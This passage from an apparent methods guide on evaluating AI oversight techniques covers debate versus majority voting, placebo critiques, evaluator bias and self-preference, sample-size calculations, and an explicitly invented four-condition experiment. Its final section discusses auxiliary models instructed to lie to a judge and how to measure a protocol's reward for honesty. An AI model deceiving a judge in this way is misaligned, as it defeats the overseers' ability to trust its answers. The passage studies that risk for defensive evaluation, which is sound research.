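| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| *MADIAVE*, GPT-4o | 85.7% | 87.9% | 86.7% |

Debate improves on a single answer in every row, but it improves on a vote only in the last row. In the first two rows, the vote also used less compute than the debate, because it counted only the answers the copies gave before debating.

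Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. They model each copy's belief as a tally of votes for each possible answer. After reading n other answers, of which c are correct, the copy updates its belief p in the correct answer:

new p = (a + c) / (N + n)

N is the size of a copy's tally, and a is the number of votes in that tally for the correct answer. Suppose a copy has 6 votes out of 10 for the correct answer, so p is 0.6. It then reads five answers from copies with the same belief, and on average three of them are correct. Its expected new belief is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 0.6. The belief is a martingale, meaning that individual copies may move towards the correct answer or away from it, but the expected belief never changes.

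The model assumes that the copies count answers and ignore the reasons for them. That is too pessimistic, since Ferreira and colleagues found that debaters corrected more answers than they spoiled, nearly always in the first exchange. But the vote improved accuracy at least as much with the same budget. We can also infer little from this result about debate before a weak judge, where the aim is to transfer ability from the debaters to the judge.

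"Matched compute" can refer to the amount of text generated, the total tokens processed, or the time taken. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, debate and voting generated almost the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because each debater had to reread the others' answers. Debate also took 1.6 times as long. A study should report all three measures and which model used the tokens, which the token control in the Arcadia Alignment study did not address.

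Technical faults can also bias the comparison. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, some debates exceeded the models' context windows, and the software cut off the excess without warning. Debate seemed 1.8 points worse than voting until they fixed this.

### Placebo critics

A critique may help only because it makes a model look at its answer again. To test this, researchers can replace the critique with a placebo, such as a general request to improve the text or a critique of a different text. Kim and colleagues tried both, using the same 8-billion-parameter model to revise the same drafts, which scored 72.3 on a writing benchmark before revision.

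| What the reviser received | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| A critique from an untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| A critique from a trained model with 8 billion parameters | 2.78 |

The generic critique produced about two thirds of the large critic's gain and about a third of the trained critic's. The remaining 1.77 points of the trained critic's gain depend on its feedback on the particular draft.

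In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) proposes a two-stage test in which feedback must first beat no feedback and then beat a placebo with the same layout but no useful content. İşcan gave small programming models four attempts at each of 40 hard cases. They passed the visible tests in 10 cases with information about typical errors and in 12 with the placebo. This difference is well within chance, and İşcan points out that the experiment doesn't prove that the placebo and the error information are equally good.

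Placebos take little work to create, because researchers can reuse critiques they already have, but they can lower performance. A critique of a different text contains bad advice, which probably explains why it did worse than no critique in the table. The trained critic's advantage is 1.77 points over no critique and 2.23 over the placebo. The form of a prompt can also lower accuracy. When Ferreira and colleagues gave three debaters nearly identical personalities, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 4.3 points.

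If a judge gives the same verdicts with real and placebo critiques, it may be ignoring all critiques or failing to understand these particular ones. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found a similar ambiguity with pictures. They edited pictures so that the correct verdict changed, then checked whether the model's verdict changed too. On one set of 22 questions, Llama 3.2 Vision scored zero, as it would if it ignored the pictures. Yet it spotted a planted error every time when the pictures were unedited. A study with placebo critiques therefore also needs a few critiques that point out an obvious fault, to confirm that the judge can respond to critiques.

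### An evaluator from another family

If a model rather than an answer key or a hidden test decides the final score, that evaluator should be unrelated to the auxiliary model. Li and colleagues measured how the bias depends on the relationship between evaluator and teacher. The leakage score was 23.6% when the evaluator was also the teacher, 8.9% when it was another model from the same series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series by the same developer.

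Choosing another developer does not guarantee independence, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The full similarity measure of Goel and colleagues uses the probabilities that two models give to each option in a multiple-choice question. If the models give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), then:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

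chance agreement = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) / (k − 1)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. Suppose there are four options and both averages are 0.7. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, the similarity is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.25.

Evaluators favour models similar to themselves, so researchers with several capable evaluators to choose from can measure how similar each one is to the auxiliary model and pick the least similar.

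Some apparent self-preference is only poor judgement. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at comparisons in which an evaluator's own answer was the worse one. On one set of instructions, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of winning and other models' equally inferior answers 32.7%, so only 4.9 percentage points are real self-preference. Across all the experiments, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for about 90% of the self-preference found with the usual measure. An unrelated but weak evaluator may therefore be a worse choice than a strong one with a slight bias.

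With several evaluators, researchers can estimate the bias and remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) holds the candidate model fixed and asks whether it gets more support from the evaluator of its own family than from the others. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, uses a regression for the same purpose:

log-odds of a bad verdict = evaluator's strictness + response model's failure rate + b × same family

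The last variable is 1 if the evaluator and the response model come from the same developer and 0 otherwise. The estimate of b was negative, so evaluators judged models from their own developer slightly more leniently.

Strictness needs its own term because evaluators differ a great deal. Patel and colleagues had five of them score the same answers, and their raw scores differed by up to 8.2 points. The statistical model behind *GIM* includes a fixed effect, γ, for each evaluator:

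log-odds of the score = a(θ − b) + γ + error

In this formula, θ is the ability of the tested model, b is the difficulty of the problem, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. An evaluator with a γ of 0.3 would raise a typical 70% score to 76%, but a 95% score only to 96%, so subtracting a constant number of points would not correct for it. A fixed effect removes general leniency but not leniency towards one family or method, which is why the *CAREBench* regression has an extra term.

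### Testing the evaluator before using it

A null test gives the evaluator a comparison with no difference in it. It has to be paired with comparisons that contain real differences, because an evaluator that always declares a tie would pass the null test. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave models two identical answers and counted how often they named a winner. Qwen2.5 32B never named one in 102 cases. But when the answers differed, it picked the better one only 58.8% of the time with strict instructions, compared with 82.4% with neutral instructions.

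Usami and colleagues define a judge as a complete configuration, including the prompt, the settings and the software that reads the verdict. A result for one configuration may not hold if one of these parts changes.

The order of the answers also affects which one wins. In *Who Judges Matters*, swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Scoring many answers in one prompt also makes the scores depend on each other. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of research proposals right after rejecting one, and 66.6% right after accepting one. They prove that when two groups of answers share a batch, comparing their average ratings can give a biased result, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias. Researchers can model the order effects, or avoid the problem by scoring each answer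 in a separate conversation.

Finally, a small set of human labels can correct for an evaluator's errors. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate this way, and the same formula works for correct answers:

share accepted = f + (t − f) × share correct

Here t is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If t is 0.9, f is 0.2 and 75% of the answers are correct, the evaluator accepts 72.5%. Suppose a method polishes the wrong answers without correcting any, and f rises to 0.3. The evaluator now accepts 75%, so the method appears to have gained 2.5 points. Ruling this out requires human labels from every condition, not just the baseline.

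### An invented experiment with four conditions

All the numbers in this experiment are invented. A small model, the judge, decides whether programs are correct. The method is a review, in which an auxiliary model looks for faults and the judge reads its findings before deciding. The weak auxiliary model is a second copy of the judge, and the strong one is much larger. Without the method, the auxiliary model gives the verdict itself. Hidden tests determine which verdicts are right, and the scores are percentages.

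| | Weak model | Strong model | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 62 | 75 | 13 |
| Method | 68 | 78 | 10 |
| Gain from the method | 6 | 3 | −3 |

A study with only the top-left and bottom-right scores would report a gain of 16 points for the review. The other two scores show that the review adds 6 points with the weak model and 3 with the strong one. The interaction is therefore −3, which means that the benefits of the review and the stronger model partly overlap, perhaps because the review catches mistakes that the strong model would not have made.

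Because of the interaction, the split of the 16 points depends on the order. If the strong model comes first, it gets 13 points and the method gets 3. If the method comes first, it gets 6 and the strong model gets 10. Averaging over both orders gives each its Shapley value, a way of sharing credit that comes from game theory:

method = (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5

strong model = (13 + 10) / 2 = 11.5

Few decisions depend on the average, although it is a fair summary. A developer who has only the small model should look at the 6, and one who already uses the large model for verdicts should look at the 3. A researcher who cares about systems stronger than any trusted helper should look mainly at the weak column.

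Some of the 6-point gain may not come from the content of the reviews. If a placebo review from the weak model raised the score from 62 to 65, half of the gain would come from taking a second look.

### How many items the experiment needs

Suppose each condition uses 500 separate programs. The standard error of the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

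With scores of 0.75 and 0.78, the standard error of the difference is about 0.027, or 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the method's 3-point gain runs from about −2 to 8 points. If the true gain were 3 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual significance level, each condition needs:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

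The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,100 programs per condition. The interaction is even harder to detect because it combines the errors of all four scores. Its standard error with 500 programs is 4.0 points, and detecting an interaction of −3 would take about 7,100 programs per condition. The method's average gain is easier to detect because, although it also uses all four scores, averaging halves the standard error to 2.0 points. A gain of 4.5 points would therefore just reach significance.

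Using the same programs in every condition helps a great deal. Most programs are easy or hard in all conditions, and those tell us nothing about the method. What matters is how many verdicts change. Let b be the share that the method corrects and c the share that it spoils:

SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

If the method corrects 6% of the strong model's verdicts and spoils 3%, the standard error with 500 programs falls to 1.3 points. The experiment then needs about 780 programs, compared with more than 12,000 if each of the four conditions uses its own 3,100. If the verdicts change more often, say 9% corrected and 6% spoiled, it needs about 1,300. Using the same programs in both conditions would stop helping only if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, in which case they would differ on 36% of the programs.

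*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons of this kind and for clustered data, where several results come from the same problem. Five attempts at each of 100 problems give 500 results, but if attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, those results carry only about as much information as 167 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, cites evidence that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report.

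Small samples are a particular problem for placebo controls because the effects left to detect are small. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), AI judges were right in 45.0% of cases with no explanation of a prediction, 45.8% with a placebo explanation and 47.9% with a real one. With 240 verdicts for each kind of explanation, the 2-point difference between real and placebo could easily be due to chance.

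A lack of significance also doesn't show that a method adds nothing. In the invented experiment, an interval from −2 to 8 is consistent with both a useless method and a very good one. To show that a method adds nothing, researchers have to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this in its design, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model.

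### From four conditions to a regression

Two auxiliary models can't show how the method's value changes with ability, since any two points lie on a line. With more models, researchers can fit a regression:

score = b₀ + b₁M + b₂C + b₃MC

M is 1 if the method is used and 0 otherwise, and C is the auxiliary model's measured capability. The coefficient b₃ measures how the method's gain changes as capability rises.

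Suppose the invented weak model gives correct verdicts on 60% of a separate set of programs and the strong model on 80%, and let C be the number of points above 60. The four scores then give:

score = 62 + 6M + 0.65C − 0.15MC

The gain from the method is 6 − 0.15C, which is 6 points for the weak model and 3 for the strong one. If the line continued that far, the gain would be 1.5 points for a model that judged 90% of programs correctly. The researchers would need at least five or six models to find out whether the line does continue. Adding programs can't make up for having too few models, because a single unusual model could change the line's slope.

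C has to measure capability at the judging task. A model's size or leaderboard rank is a poor substitute, because producing answers and checking them are different skills, as Xie and colleagues' results with a trained critic suggest. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, even high ratings of the critiques didn't reliably predict better revisions, so the best measure of a critic may be how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

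The capability test should also use the same model settings as the experiment. In *GIM*, Gemma 4 31B scored about one logit lower with thinking off than with a medium thinking budget. The test also needs its own items. Otherwise, a model that does well on the shared items by chance will get both a higher capability estimate and a higher score in the experiment.

A poor measure of capability matters most when the design is unbalanced. If researchers test every model both with and without the method, errors in C mostly make b₃ less accurate. But if they pool results from different studies that usually paired the method with a stronger model, b₁ includes the effect of any ability that C misses, so the model's ability is again credited to the method.

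### When the auxiliary model may lie

These controls all measure accuracy with cooperative models, so they don't show whether a method protects against a dishonest one. The agent score difference of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues can test this, but it requires running every condition with both a truthful and a lying model, which roughly doubles the compute.

Comparing a judge's accuracy with and without debaters is unfair if the debaters have read a text that the judge has not. The agent score difference also solves this problem by providing a different baseline. For an unaided judge, it is the gap between the log-probabilities the judge already gives to the true and false answers. This gap measures how strongly a model would be rewarded for honesty if it only had to agree with what the judge believed. A protocol is useful to the extent that it rewards honesty more than this baseline does,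 whatever the debaters have read.

To predict how a protocol will work with more capable models, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also define an expected agent score:

expected score = q log p(true) + (1 − q) log p(false)

Here p(true) and p(false) are the judge's probabilities for the model's answer when the model argues for the truth and for a falsehood, and q is the chance that the model chooses the truth. They let q depend on the incentive:

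q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

If the agent score difference (ASD) is 0.29, as in the earlier example, and β is 0.1, the model would choose the truth about 95% of the time. A larger β means the model responds less to the incentive, so q, the probability that it chooses the truth, moves towards one half.

In their trial on school mathematics, where only the stronger models had a calculator, models that were better at persuading the judge in debate also had a larger agent score difference, so the reward for honesty grew with ability. Consultancy showed no such trend. This comparison uses the same idea as the regression above, with honesty in place of accuracy.

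The trend covers only five debaters of limited ability, which lied only when instructed to, so it is a reason for some optimism about debate but not a forecast.

### A short reporting checklist

- Give the scores for all four combinations of method and auxiliary model, and name any combination that you did not run.
- Give the auxiliary model's own score on the judging task, with the best prompt you found and the settings you used in the experiment.
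- State the number of calls, the tokens generated, the tokens processed and the time taken in each condition, and include a majority vote with the same budget.
- For critiques, include a generic placebo, a shuffled one and a few obvious faults that the judge should accept.
- Name the evaluator, its relationship to every other model in the study, and its results on identical answers and on answers of known quality.
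- Use the same items in every condition, and report paired differences with standard errors that allow for repeated questions.
- Before claiming that a method adds nothing, state the smallest gain that the experiment could have detected.
- Before claiming that a method makes a system safer, test it with an auxiliary model that is trying to mislead the judge.
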